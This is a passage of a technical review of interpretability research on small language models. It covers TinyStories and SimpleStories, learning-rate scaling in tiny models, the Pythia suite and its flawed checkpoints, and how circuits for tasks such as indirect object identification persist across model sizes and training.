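The bigger advantage of TinyStories is that researchers can train their own models on it. They can change the architecture or the training method and retrain, dozens of times if necessary, whereas researchers who study GPT-2 have to work with the model OpenAI released.

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models in this way. They wanted neurons that each do one thing, so they made the MLP layers wider and let only the $K$ most active neurons in a layer pass on their output for any token. Their grid covered seven widths and five settings of $K$, including no limit. The loss roughly followed

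$$\mathcal{L} = 1.696\,M^{-0.038}\,K^{-0.015}$$

where $M$ is the number of neurons in an MLP layer divided by the width of the residual stream. Cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 makes the model worse, but making the layer about 2.3 times as wide compensates for it. Nobody could have drawn this curve from a few downloaded models.

The group studied one of the 35 models closely. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, of which only eight are active at a time, and it scored 86.6% on the description test. An equally wide model with no limit on active neurons scored 66.7%, so most of the gain came from the limit. The model's circuits are small. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", it gives "eat" a probability of 0.98, and 11 neurons reproduce 95% of that. The group tried 15 more prompts, and in 14 of them a circuit of at most 50 neurons did as well.

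Since the neurons in this model are known and mostly interpretable, they can be used to check the results of other methods. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer and checked whether the learned features matched the real neurons. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the transcoder's features averaged 0.709 and the autoencoder's 0.465. They also trained an ordinary MLP layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each of its neurons mixed roughly 150 of the original neurons, much as the superposition hypothesis predicts.

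A different use came from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, who wanted to control where in a model a topic is stored, so that they could delete it later. They chose stories that mention forests, trees or woodland, about a fifth of their TinyStories-style data, and a model with 28 million parameters. The method has three steps:

1. Add extra neurons to certain layers.
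2. Train from scratch, but on chosen words in the forest stories, reduce or even reverse the learning of the original neurons in those layers, so that the extra ones do most of the learning.
3. Delete the extra neurons and train briefly on the other stories to repair the damage.

The obvious alternative is to remove the forest stories and train a new model on the rest. This works well when every forest story is labelled. When only some were labelled, Cloud and colleagues' method did better than filtering, apparently because the model also came to rely on the extra neurons for unlabelled forest stories. Each such comparison requires training new models, which is practical at 28 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues then showed that the method also works on a model with 700 million.

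### SimpleStories

By 2025 TinyStories had become a standard test bed, and its faults were well known. Finke noted in *SimpleStories* (2025) that a search for the name on the AI Alignment Forum, where many interpretability researchers post, returned 23 results. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had included a better version of the dataset in its list of project ideas, saying that the original was formulaic and small and contained strange characters.

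Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) introduced a replacement for TinyStories in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*. They found that 59% of the stories in TinyStories contain the phrase "once upon a time", and that the dataset also has duplicates, garbled characters and some graphic violence. Its stories have no labels describing their content, which makes it hard to train a model on, say, only the sad ones.

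For the new dataset, GPT-4o-mini wrote about 2 million stories in English and as many in Japanese. Each prompt specified a theme, topic, style and narrative feature (such as betrayal, pirates, noir and a twist ending) instead of three random words. To vary the openings, prompts also specified what kind of word each story should start with and that word's first letter. The most common four-word phrase is now "took a deep breath", which appears in 7.5% of stories. The prompt settings can also be used as labels for the stories, although some are unreliable. GPT-4o-mini could identify a story's topic 49% of the time but its style only 14.5% of the time.

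The SimpleStories models have between 1.25 million and 35 million parameters, including embeddings, and each trains in at most 12 hours on one A100. TinyStories-33M has 68 million parameters when its embeddings are counted, because it uses GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The SimpleStories vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, chosen to suit the stories and to keep word parts such as "un" and "ing" intact.

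Finke and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini rated stories from even their smaller models above those from TinyStories-33M, though TinyStories-33M came close to their best model on grammar. They describe this as better sample efficiency, but they compared finished models, which doesn't show how much text each one needed. Much of the gain came from the vocabulary. Replacing GPT-2's vocabulary with the new one raised the 35-million-parameter model's coherence by 26.7 points out of 100 and its overall quality by 27.5. They never trained a TinyStories model with a vocabulary made for TinyStories, so it's unclear how much the better training stories contributed.

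The evidence on interpretability is narrower than the abstract suggests. Finke and colleagues trained a one-layer model on each dataset, with MLP layers simple enough to read from the weights, and looked at the strongest links from one token to the next. In both models, many of these links joined the pieces of a split word, such as "decor" and "ations". The TinyStories model also had many links for stock phrases, and its strongest link ran from the start marker to "once". Another 6–10% of its strong links involved garbled characters. The SimpleStories model had less of this clutter, which should save researchers some time. The comparison does not test whether its neurons or circuits are easier to explain, and Finke and colleagues acknowledge that there is no good substitute for researchers' own judgement of that.

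The labels for each story's theme, topic, style and narrative feature may prove more useful. Finke and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict these labels from the models' activations. For every model except the smallest, the classifiers did better than GPT-4o-mini did from the text. Classifiers trained on a model with random weights reached only about 40% of the accuracy achieved with the trained model, so most of the information came from training.

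### What fluency on stories leaves out

A model that writes fluent stories may have almost no other knowledge. When prompted for the language people speak in France, the 28-million-parameter TinyStories model gave English and a one-layer model gave Spanish, though a 33-million-parameter model gave the correct answer. The stories also contain no code, so a TinyStories model could not develop a circuit like the one for function documentation in Nanda's four-layer toy model.

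This limits which mechanisms researchers can find. Korznikov and colleagues say that abstract reasoning, world knowledge and long-range dependencies are beyond models of this size trained on these stories. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), which also used TinyStories, predicts that highly intricate circuits are beyond such models too, but suggests that simple ones like the name circuit could still form. A larger language model wrote every sentence of the training data by following a template, so a tidy circuit may reflect a pattern in GPT-3.5's writing. Researchers could check for this by looking for the same circuit in a small model trained on text that people wrote.

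### Do very small models follow the same training rules?

Anyone who trains a model must choose a learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, and a batch size, here the number of tokens per update. Large laboratories fit formulas for the best values. One of these, Step Law (Li and colleagues, 2025), was fitted on models with 59 million to 1 billion parameters. Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026) tested it on far smaller models in *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*

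They completed 935 training runs on TinyStories, nearly all on models with between 255,000 and 2 million parameters, not counting embeddings. With $N$ for the number of parameters and $D$ for the number of training tokens, the best learning rate $\eta$ and batch size $B$ were:

| | Learning rate | Batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Step Law | $\eta = 1.79\,N^{-0.713}D^{0.307}$ | $B = 0.58\,D^{0.571}$ |
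| Fitted on the small models | $\eta = 0.0985\,N^{-0.508}D^{0.238}$ | $B = 0.00036\,D^{0.931}$ |

As in Step Law, the best learning rate and batch size for tiny models follow power laws, and the best batch size depends on the amount of text but not on the size of the model. However, the learning rates Step Law gives were typically four times too high across the main runs. For a 2-million-parameter model trained on 134 million tokens, it gives 0.0178, while the best rate was 0.0044. In the first set of experiments, following Step Law raised the loss by a median of 3.6%, compared with under 0.1% at the sizes it was made for. Someone who trains tiny models with a recipe for large ones could therefore end up studying badly trained networks.

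Model size may not fully explain the overshoot. Romanyukov and colleagues also used different text, a vocabulary of only 2,048 tokens and a different warm-up (the period at the start when the learning rate rises), and they ran each setting with a single seed. The overshoot shrank as the models grew, from about five times at 255,000 parameters to just over three at 2 million. But at 59 million parameters and 2 billion tokens, where Li and colleagues had measurements, extending Romanyukov and colleagues' formula still gives only half of Step Law's learning rate. Either the scaling rule changes somewhere between the scales of the two studies, or the stories and the tiny vocabulary account for part of the difference. Training a few of the small models on ordinary web text would help to distinguish these explanations.

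## The Pythia suite and its training checkpoints

To study how a general language model develops during training, and whether a larger one develops the same way, researchers need a model suite, which is a set of models trained by the same recipe at several sizes, with checkpoints (copies saved during training) for each. Researchers who train story models can save as many checkpoints as they like, but those models learn little beyond the stories. GPT-2 was trained on ordinary web pages, but OpenAI published only the finished weights. EleutherAI built a suite for this research, and *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) explains how and why.

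### What earlier suites lacked

Biderman and colleagues wanted models and training data that anyone could download, a record of the exact data each model had trained on by each checkpoint, and the same design at every size. None of the six suites they reviewed met all three conditions.

| Suite | Sizes | Models | Checkpoints | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 124M–1.5B | 4 | 1 | Final weights only |
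| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | about 350M–175B | 4 | 1 | Paid access, with limits on research |
| GPT-Neo (EleutherAI) | 125M–20B | 6 | 30 | Code, tokeniser and data order vary between models |
| OPT (Meta) | 125M–175B | 9 | 2 | Training data not public |
| T5 (Google) | 60M–11B | 5 | 1 | Final weights only |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | 560M–176B | 5 | 8 | Data on application; small undocumented differences in what each model read |
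| Pythia (EleutherAI) | 70M–12B | 8 | 154 | – |

The checkpoint column gives the number for the model with the fewest checkpoints in each suite, because a comparison across sizes can only use points in training that every size has. GPT-Neo came closest to being a consistent suite, and researchers often treated it as one. But if its largest model behaves differently from its smallest, the cause could be a difference in the tokeniser or the order of the data rather than size.

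### One recipe at every size

EleutherAI trained each of the eight sizes twice, once on the Pile, a collection of English-language datasets, and once on a version of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. Each model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, and all models trained on the same version received the data in the same order. The original Pile has 334 billion tokens, so training on it ended before one full pass. The deduplicated version has 207 billion, so training on it began a second pass at around step 99,000 of 143,000. Removing duplicates had no clear effect on benchmark scores.

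A step is one update of the parameters, based on a batch of 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens each. EleutherAI also published a script that rebuilds the batches, so a researcher can look up the passages used to train any model at, say, step 50,000.

| Model | Parameters without embeddings | Layers | Width | A100-hours for one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 1.2M | 6 | 128 | – |
| 31M | 4.7M | 6 | 256 | – |
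| 70M | 19M | 6 | 512 | 510 |
| 160M | 85M | 12 | 768 | 1,030 |
| 410M | 302M | 24 | 1,024 | 2,540 |
| 1B | 806M | 16 | 2,048 | 4,830 |
| 1.4B | 1.2B | 24 | 2,048 | 7,120 |
| 2.8B | 2.5B | 32 | 2,560 | 14,240 |
| 6.9B | 6.4B | 32 | 4,096 | 33,500 |
| 12B | 11.3B | 36 | 5,120 | 72,300 |

EleutherAI added the two smallest models after the paper came out. Their sizes here come from *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, in which Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) counted the parameters in the released files.

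The small models' names are misleading because their parameter counts include the embedding and unembedding matrices. These make up 73% of the 70M model and more than 90% of the 14M, but only about 4% of the 12B. Until January 2023, EleutherAI called the 70M model "19M", and Biderman and colleagues still recommend leaving out embeddings when comparing sizes. The architecture also doesn't scale uniformly with size. The 1B model has fewer layers than the 410M and half as many heads in each, so an apparent effect of size around that point may be an effect of depth.

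The embeddings take up so much space partly because Pythia, unlike GPT-2, uses separate matrices for reading tokens in and for scoring possible next tokens. Its direct path from token to logits therefore doesn't have to be symmetric. Biderman and colleagues kept the matrices separate because earlier work had suggested this makes interpretability research easier.

Another choice changes the arithmetic of each block. In GPT-2, the MLP layer reads the residual stream after the attention heads of the same block have written to it. In Pythia, both read the same input:

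$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1})$$

An MLP layer therefore can't use the output of the attention heads in the same block, and the first MLP layer's output depends only on the current token. *Basic facts about language models during training*, an early outside analysis of the checkpoints by the AI safety company Conjecture, suggests treating that first MLP layer as an extension of the embedding. Researchers who move from GPT-2 small to Pythia-160M have to account for this difference, even though the two models have the same number of layers and heads.

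Biderman and colleagues adopted the parallel layout because it was becoming common in the largest models, although the usual advice was to avoid it below about 6 billion parameters. They expected the small models to perform somewhat worse as a result, but the models matched OPT models of the same size. They also used the same batch size for every model, four to eight times the usual size for models under 1 billion parameters, and this caused no problems. Both choices made the small models more like large ones, which suits researchers who hope that findings from small models will apply to larger ones.

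### The price of training and the price of a download

EleutherAI trained two models of each size and then retrained all of them, using 544,280 A100 GPU-hours in total. Training one model of each size took 136,070 hours, more than half of them for the 12B model. In the first release, three sizes used a larger batch than the rest, and the learning rate fell to zero in the two largest models but only to a tenth of its peak in the others. According to EleutherAI's model card for *Pythia-6.9B*, benchmark performance did not differ between the original and retrained models.

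This is also why the original suite has only one training run per size and dataset. Biderman and colleagues estimated that 25 random seeds would cost about $10 million, or $400,000 per seed. (Other runs with new seeds have appeared since.)

The finished Pythia-160M is about a 0.3 GB download. Following its training through saved checkpoints requires more disk space but not much else. The checkpoints Wang, Tang and Qi stored take up 24 GB for the 70M model, 54 GB for the 160M and 436 GB for the 1.4B. For the largest models, even storage becomes an obstacle, since all 154 checkpoints of the 12B model would need about 3.6 TB at two bytes per parameter.

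### What the checkpoints can miss

EleutherAI saved each model before training, then at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. Since a step covers 1,024 × 2,048 = 2,097,152 tokens, the early checkpoints fall here:

| Step | Tokens read |
|---|---|
| 256 | 0.5 billion |
| 512 | 1.1 billion |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion |
| 2,000 | 4.2 billion |
| 3,000 | 6.3 billion |

A change that occurs between 2 and 5 billion tokens is therefore visible at only two points. Only one Pythia checkpoint falls between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the range in which Olsson and colleagues found a jump in in-context learning in their own models. The spacing also makes it hard to settle disagreements about when a change occurred. For Pythia's batch and context sizes, the formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted predicts that induction heads appear at about 0.8 billion tokens, or step 390,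 while Yin and Steinhardt place their appearance at around step 1,000. Part of the difference may come from the threshold each group used to identify an induction head, but only one saved checkpoint lies between the two steps.

Researchers can fill the gaps between a small model's released checkpoints by retraining it. Early in training, Pythia-160M goes through a period in which it does worse than chance at indirect object identification, the task of choosing the right name. The Hugging Face user teys7007 says in *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* that the released checkpoints are too far apart to show this period properly. The retrained model has a checkpoint every 50 steps through this period and performs worst at step 2,850. At EleutherAI's original training speed, the first 3,000 steps take about 22 A100-hours for a 160M model and about 1,500 for the 12B model.

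### Three case studies

Biderman and colleagues demonstrated the suite with three experiments that no earlier one would have allowed.

Biderman and colleagues used Pythia's checkpoints to test how much of a model's gender bias comes from the pronouns in its training text. They took four models trained on deduplicated data (70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B) back to a point 21 billion tokens before the end of training, then repeated that last 7% with the same text in the same order, but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For the 1.4B model, they also repeated the last 63 billion tokens, or 21%. Comparing models trained on two different datasets would not have isolated the effect of pronouns, because the datasets would differ in many other ways.

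On a test of which pronoun a model pairs with an occupation, stereotyped answers became less common at every model size, and the 6.9B model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. A second test compares the probability of a stereotyped sentence with that of a less stereotyped version. Bias on this test also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which were more biased to begin with. General language ability barely declined. However, neither test was designed for models that generate text, and scores on the second were so noisy over training that Biderman and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was changing or the test was unreliable.

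Some of the Pythia researchers expected models to memorise text seen late in training more than text seen early, because the models would have had less time to absorb it into general knowledge. To test this, the team gave a model the first 32 tokens of each of its roughly 146 million training passages and counted a passage as memorised if the model reproduced the next 32 tokens exactly.

If position in training makes no difference and each batch contains $\lambda$ memorised passages on average, the number $n$ in a given batch should follow a Poisson distribution:

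$$P(n) = \frac{\lambda^n e^{-\lambda}}{n!}$$

If models memorised late text much more often, the late batches would contain many more memorised passages than the early ones, and the counts would be too spread out to fit the formula. In the 12B models, the counts fit it extremely well. The test compares the overall spread of the counts with the formula and doesn't look directly for a trend, so a slight drift could have gone unnoticed, but a large effect of order would not. Developers therefore can't prevent memorisation by moving sensitive text to the beginning. Biderman and colleagues suggest putting it there anyway, because developers could then discover any memorisation before training ends.

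**Term frequency.** Earlier work had shown that language models do arithmetic better with numbers that are common in their training data. Biderman and colleagues studied when in training this effect appears, and at what model size. They asked the models questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" and counted how often the first number had appeared in the text each checkpoint had read so far. The table gives each model's accuracy on the most common tenth of first numbers minus its accuracy on the least common tenth, in percentage points, with four worked examples in the prompt.

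| Step | 160M | 1B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

Biderman and colleagues describe a phase change after step 65,000, 45% of the way through training, when models with 2.8 billion parameters or more begin to depend on frequency and smaller models mostly don't. The multiplication results support the difference between model sizes much better than they support the timing. The frequency gap in the 2.8B model was already 34 points at step 39,000, and in both larger models it grew over most of training. The gap also depends on the prompt. Without worked examples, it ended at 42 points in the 12B model but only 4 in the 2.8B.

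The group also tested the models on trivia questions and counted how often the people and things in each question and answer appeared in the training text. Again, mainly the larger models improved as training went on.

Findings from small models may not hold for larger ones, even within a carefully controlled suite. A researcher who studied only the models up to 1B, which are the easiest to run, would have concluded that how often a number appears in the training data hardly matters for multiplication. The simplest explanation is that small models are bad at arithmetic. Those below 1 billion parameters rarely got the answers right even with 16 examples, and a model that fails on nearly everything can't do much better on common numbers than on rare ones. The same problem arises when studying the mechanism behind any skill that a small model lacks.

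### What the checkpoints are used for now

Researchers still base studies on the Pythia checkpoints more than three years after the suite's release. Some track circuits across model sizes or train sparse autoencoders on the models' activations, and others study the training process.

The 2026 paper *Learning to Read Out* questions how researchers date what a model learns. They usually record when the model starts giving the right answer, but that answer also depends on the unembedding matrix (the "readout"), which is still changing during training. Because Pythia has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, He, Shen and colleagues could study the readout on its own. In the three model sizes they examined, it changed most between about steps 512 and 1,600, within roughly the first 1% of training. EleutherAI saved only two checkpoints in that window, so its start and end are approximate.

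He and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a model's activations. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", the model has to represent that "keys" is plural. By step 512, a probe could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly from the final activations of Pythia-6.9B, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. A probe given only the prompt's tokens did no better than chance, so the model had computed whether the subject was singular or plural before it could use that information to choose the verb.

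They also passed early activations through the finished readout. In Pythia-1B at step 1,000, this raised accuracy on such sentences from 80% to 92.5%, but accuracy was only 56.6% after they rotated the finished readout to match the early one as closely as possible. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the finished readout is simply a better version of the early one, and the probes are more convincing evidence.

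To test the cause, the group trained 31-million-parameter models on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data, in Pythia's order. When the readout learned faster, the models' outputs caught up with their activations sooner, but the final loss hardly changed. The point in training when a small or half-trained model appears to learn something may therefore depend as much on its learning rate as on the skill. The causal evidence comes from one model size, with one run per setting.

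Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, asks whether information that a probe can read also affects the model's answer. The study covers six model sizes from 160M to 12B at eight checkpoints, with four kinds of task. Probes read the answer almost perfectly at every size from step 1,000 onward. Xun then pushed the activations along the direction each probe found and compared the effect on the model's answer with that of equally strong random pushes. The difference was negligible in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, the push along the probe's direction made the right answer less likely.

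This study is a useful reminder that a successful probe doesn't identify a cause, but the evidence has gaps. Xun didn't test untrained models, so the probes may have picked up something present before training. For the two largest models, measurement noise was larger than the biggest effect in the study. Pushes at several layers, or in directions chosen for their effect on the output, might still have worked.

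Some questions can be answered from the weights alone. Wang, Tang and Qi tested whether the recent movement of a model's parameters predicts their next movement. From early in training, a parameter in Pythia-70M's large weight matrices that had just gone up was slightly more likely than not to be lower five checkpoints later. Biases and normalisation parameters more often kept moving in the same direction. The whole analysis ran on CPUs and took about 10 minutes per checkpoint for the 160M model.

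### Defective checkpoints

Following a parameter from one checkpoint to the next is also a good way to find files with the wrong weights. Wang, Tang and Qi found one at step 116,000 of Pythia-1B. The model at step 115,000 is very close to the one at step 117,000, but the file between them appears to come from a different training run. The mistake dates from the first upload, and they say that users can't repair it. They excluded every measurement that involved the file. Anyone unaware of the error who plots a curve through all the 1B checkpoints could mistake it for a sudden change in the model.

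The 2.8B models have more serious problems. Xun compared the checkpoint files' hashes and found that widely copied files for the standard Pythia-2.8B contained identical weights under different step numbers. Xun switched to an intact version and recommends that everyone run the same check, because the bad files load normally and are the right size.

The deduplicated 2.8B model may also be mislabeled. Li (2026) ran a series of training experiments for *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* and concluded that this model most likely learned from the standard Pile. The term-frequency case study used the deduplicated suite, so its word counts for the 2.8B model may come from the wrong text. This would probably have little effect on how common one number is relative to another, and the 12B model shows the same pattern. The mislabeling would be a more serious problem for anyone comparing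 the two 2.8B models to measure the effect of deduplication.

Other gaps were easier to fix. Users listed missing 12B checkpoints in a Hugging Face discussion, *Step 51000 for pythia-12b missing*, and a maintainer then uploaded them.

### OLMo as a second source

The Pythia models are one family trained with one recipe, so a pattern that appears at all eight sizes may still be peculiar to Pythia. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI also come with intermediate checkpoints, and they differ from Pythia in architecture, tokeniser and training recipe. OLMo 2 also has a mid-training stage after the main one.

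He and colleagues analysed 32 checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B alongside their Pythia models. The OLMo model's readout changed most between steps 9,000 and 28,000. This was early, as in Pythia, at 1–3% of the way through the main stage. But the change was more gradual than in Pythia, and the peak wasn't clearly distinguishable from chance ($p = 0.12$). Xun repeated the probe experiment on two sizes of OLMo 2 and found a weaker form of the same pattern. Under rules set before the experiment, a test on two sizes could count only as a weak replication.

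Such checks require more storage than most work on Pythia. At two bytes per parameter, 32 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 450 GB, roughly as much as all the checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B.

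## The same tasks traced through Pythia models of different sizes

Wang and colleagues found the name circuit in a single fully trained model, GPT-2 small. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits throughout the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They concluded that studying small, fully trained models can provide insights that still apply to larger ones. This is some of the most direct evidence that findings about circuits more complicated than an induction head transfer to larger models.

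The work took little compute compared with model training. It needed at most eight A40 GPUs for a month, and the group estimated that about a quarter of that would be enough.

### Four tasks that small models can do

| Task | Prompt | Altered prompt | Measure | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Mary gives the drink | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" | 70 |
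| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | A woman's name | Logit of "he" minus logit of "she" | 70 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | The first year ends in 01 | Probability of later years minus probability of the rest | 200 |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "The key on the cabinet" | Probability of verbs that agree minus probability of verbs that don't | 200 |

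The last two tasks use probabilities because they have many right and wrong answers, and a logit difference compares only one of each.

The models rely mostly on MLP layers for the pronoun and agreement tasks, and researchers know much less about what individual MLP layers do than about what attention heads do. Tigges and colleagues therefore tracked the development of known components in only two tasks, IOI and greater-than, and used only IOI to test whether the whole algorithm persisted.

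### Scoring connections with gradients

Patching every connection at every checkpoint would have been far too slow, so the group used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) had introduced. Like attribution patching, EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate the effect of a patch, but it does so for connections and takes the gradient at several points.

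Let $z_u$ be the output of component $u$ on the normal prompt and $z'_u$ its output on the altered one, and let $x$ and $x'$ be the two prompts' token embeddings. The score of the connection from $u$ to a later component $v$ is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

where $L$ is the task measure with its sign reversed and $\nabla_v$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$. With $m = 1$, the formula uses only the gradient on the normal prompt. With larger $m$ it averages over blends of the two prompts.

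Averaging the gradients reduces the errors that flat gradients cause in attribution patching. Suppose the task measure rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. The activation is 3 on the normal prompt and 0 on the altered one, so a real patch would lower the measure by 1. The gradient at 3 is zero, so the simple method estimates no effect. If five blends of the prompts give activations of 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, the gradient is 1 at the first and 0 at the others. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.2, by the change of −3 gives an estimate of −0.6, which is still too small but no longer makes the connection look irrelevant.

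Five blends were enough in practice, and the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of connections. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the simpler method produced completely unfaithful circuits until it kept 1,000 connections, partly because it missed the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, which EAP-IG found.

Tigges and colleagues then searched for the smallest circuit that reached at least 80% of the full model's performance when every other connection carried its value from the altered prompt. For example, if the full model's logit difference was 4, the circuit had to reach at least 3.2. They considered circuits with up to 5% of the model's connections.

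IOI is one of the tasks that EAP-IG handles worst. When Hanna and colleagues scored connections in GPT-2 small by logit difference, EAP-IG's circuits levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, whereas circuits built from real patching soon passed 80%. It therefore matters that Tigges and colleagues also checked the IOI circuit with path patching.

### What stayed the same

Every model except the 70M ended up performing about equally well on each task, and larger models mostly didn't learn the tasks sooner. On greater-than, all models above 160M learned at roughly the same rate. On IOI, the models from 410M to 2.8B learned fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models had learning curves more like that of the 160M. (The group measured the two largest models' performance but didn't look for their circuits.)

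The components appeared at similar times too. Most models' induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens, in line with the transition that Olsson and colleagues described. Successor heads, which raise the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", formed around the same time, and the models learned the greater-than task immediately afterwards. Name-mover heads formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement on IOI.

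The timing is only roughly similar across models. The later limit is four times the earlier one, and Pythia has only a few checkpoints in between. All the models also read the same text in the same order. Tigges and colleagues tentatively suggest that models learn a skill once they have seen enough examples of it. If so, the Pythia models should learn it at similar times whatever their size, but a model trained on different text might learn it at a different time.

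The evidence on the algorithm comes from the IOI task, where the group found much the same three steps in Pythia-160M as in GPT-2 small. First, induction heads detect the repeated name, joined by duplicate-token heads in the larger models. S-inhibition heads then steer the name-mover heads. In the final step, the name movers copy the right name and copy-suppression heads lower the score of the wrong one.

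For each step, they calculated how much of the effect came from heads of the expected kind:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{effect of removing the identified heads}}{\text{effect of removing all heads that could contribute}}$$

In models from 160M to 2.8B parameters, the scores were generally above 50%, and the final step, in which heads act directly on the prediction, scored above 70%. No score changed dramatically after the circuit had formed. The group tested every checkpoint after that point for the 160M model and about a third of those available for the larger models.

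So the same outline fits models that differ in size by a factor of nearly 20. But a score of 50% means that heads outside the explanation account for half of the effect, and some steps had looser criteria than others. A name mover had to copy names in more than 10% of cases, which is already lenient. For the earliest step, a head needed only an above-average score for induction or for attending to duplicates, which is weak evidence that the larger models detect the repeated name in the same way.

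### What changed

The attention heads filling each role changed much more during training than the roles did. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 began to act as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Its main successor lost that function late in training, just as a head in the last layer took it up. Performance hardly changed during these shifts. The researchers suspected that the model's ability to compensate for damaged heads also keeps it working through such changes, but they didn't test this.

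The components in the circuit also changed, more in the 70M and 160M models than in larger ones, and sometimes late in training. Some of this change may be noise. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that circuits from this family of methods are unstable, because importance scores vary between inputs and a cutoff turns small differences in score into different circuits. With only 70 IOI sentences, some components would probably move in and out of the circuit even if the model did not change. The change in the name-mover head is harder to dismiss as noise, since researchers calculate the copying score from the head's weights.

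The algorithm differed between models. The 160M circuit lacked the duplicate-token heads found in the larger ones, so someone who studied only the 160M model would have missed one of the ways the larger models detect a repeated name.

Copy-suppression heads have opposite effects on the answer in GPT-2 small and Pythia. These heads lower the score of a word that appeared earlier in the text and that the model is about to predict. In GPT-2 small this works against the right answer, and Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers. In Pythia it helps, because both names are already likely by the time the heads act, and the heads mostly suppress the one that has appeared more often, which is the wrong one. Researchers therefore can't assume that the same type of head has the same effect in both families.

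Circuits in larger models had more components. The correlation between model size and the average number of components was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both IOI and agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. Tigges and colleagues attribute this to more heads sharing each role in larger models, rather than each head becoming more specialised.

These correlations rest on at most six model sizes, and with six points a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Only the correlation for the greater-than task does. The averages also include early checkpoints, when the models couldn't yet do the tasks and the circuits mean little. Larger Pythia models usually have more heads (144 in the 160M, 384 in the 1.4B), so a circuit can gain heads while making up a smaller share of the model. Circuits probably grow with model size, but these figures don't show that larger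 models are proportionally harder to explain.

### How the choice of tasks favours agreement

Tigges and colleagues had to choose tasks that even their smaller models could learn, because there is no point looking for a circuit in a model that can't do the task. The 70M model never learned IOI, so they left it out of the comparison of algorithms, and its failure doesn't count as a disagreement.

The filter probably does more than remove individual models. A task that a 160-million-parameter model can do must have a solution that fits in twelve layers, and a larger model can use that solution too. Harder tasks may allow several solutions, some of which fit only in a larger model. The group think such tasks may well show different trends. The Pythia case study on multiplication had already found such a difference between small and large models.

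The group looked for types of attention head that earlier research had described, mostly in GPT-2 small, so if a larger model had a new mechanism alongside the familiar one, it would show up only as a lower score.

Agreement across model sizes is weaker on at least one less familiar task. In *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas traced how models represent who did what to whom. They describe the circuits as only moderately conserved across model sizes, with 24–51% overlap in components. But sharing components is different from sharing an algorithm, as the changing heads in Pythia-160M show.

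### The same task in other families

All the models in the 2024 study share the same design, dataset and training recipe. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, instead compared Pythia with GPT-2, using a method that doesn't require a description of the models' algorithms. They altered parts of each model outside its known IOI circuit to make variants that should still use the same algorithm. They then checked whether they could distinguish a model's own variants from the other model by the similarity of their internal activations. If they can't, the two models count as equivalent.

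On this measure, average agreement within the two families was 0.73 and 0.92, while between them it was 0.13. Pythia-2.8B counted as equivalent to Pythia-160M. The method had worked on small transformers with known algorithms, separating those that sort a list from those that count its items. But the test on language models isn't independent of the earlier work, because Sun and Toneva used circuits from that work to decide which parts to alter. Models trained on the same text may also have similar activations for reasons unrelated to how they choose a name.

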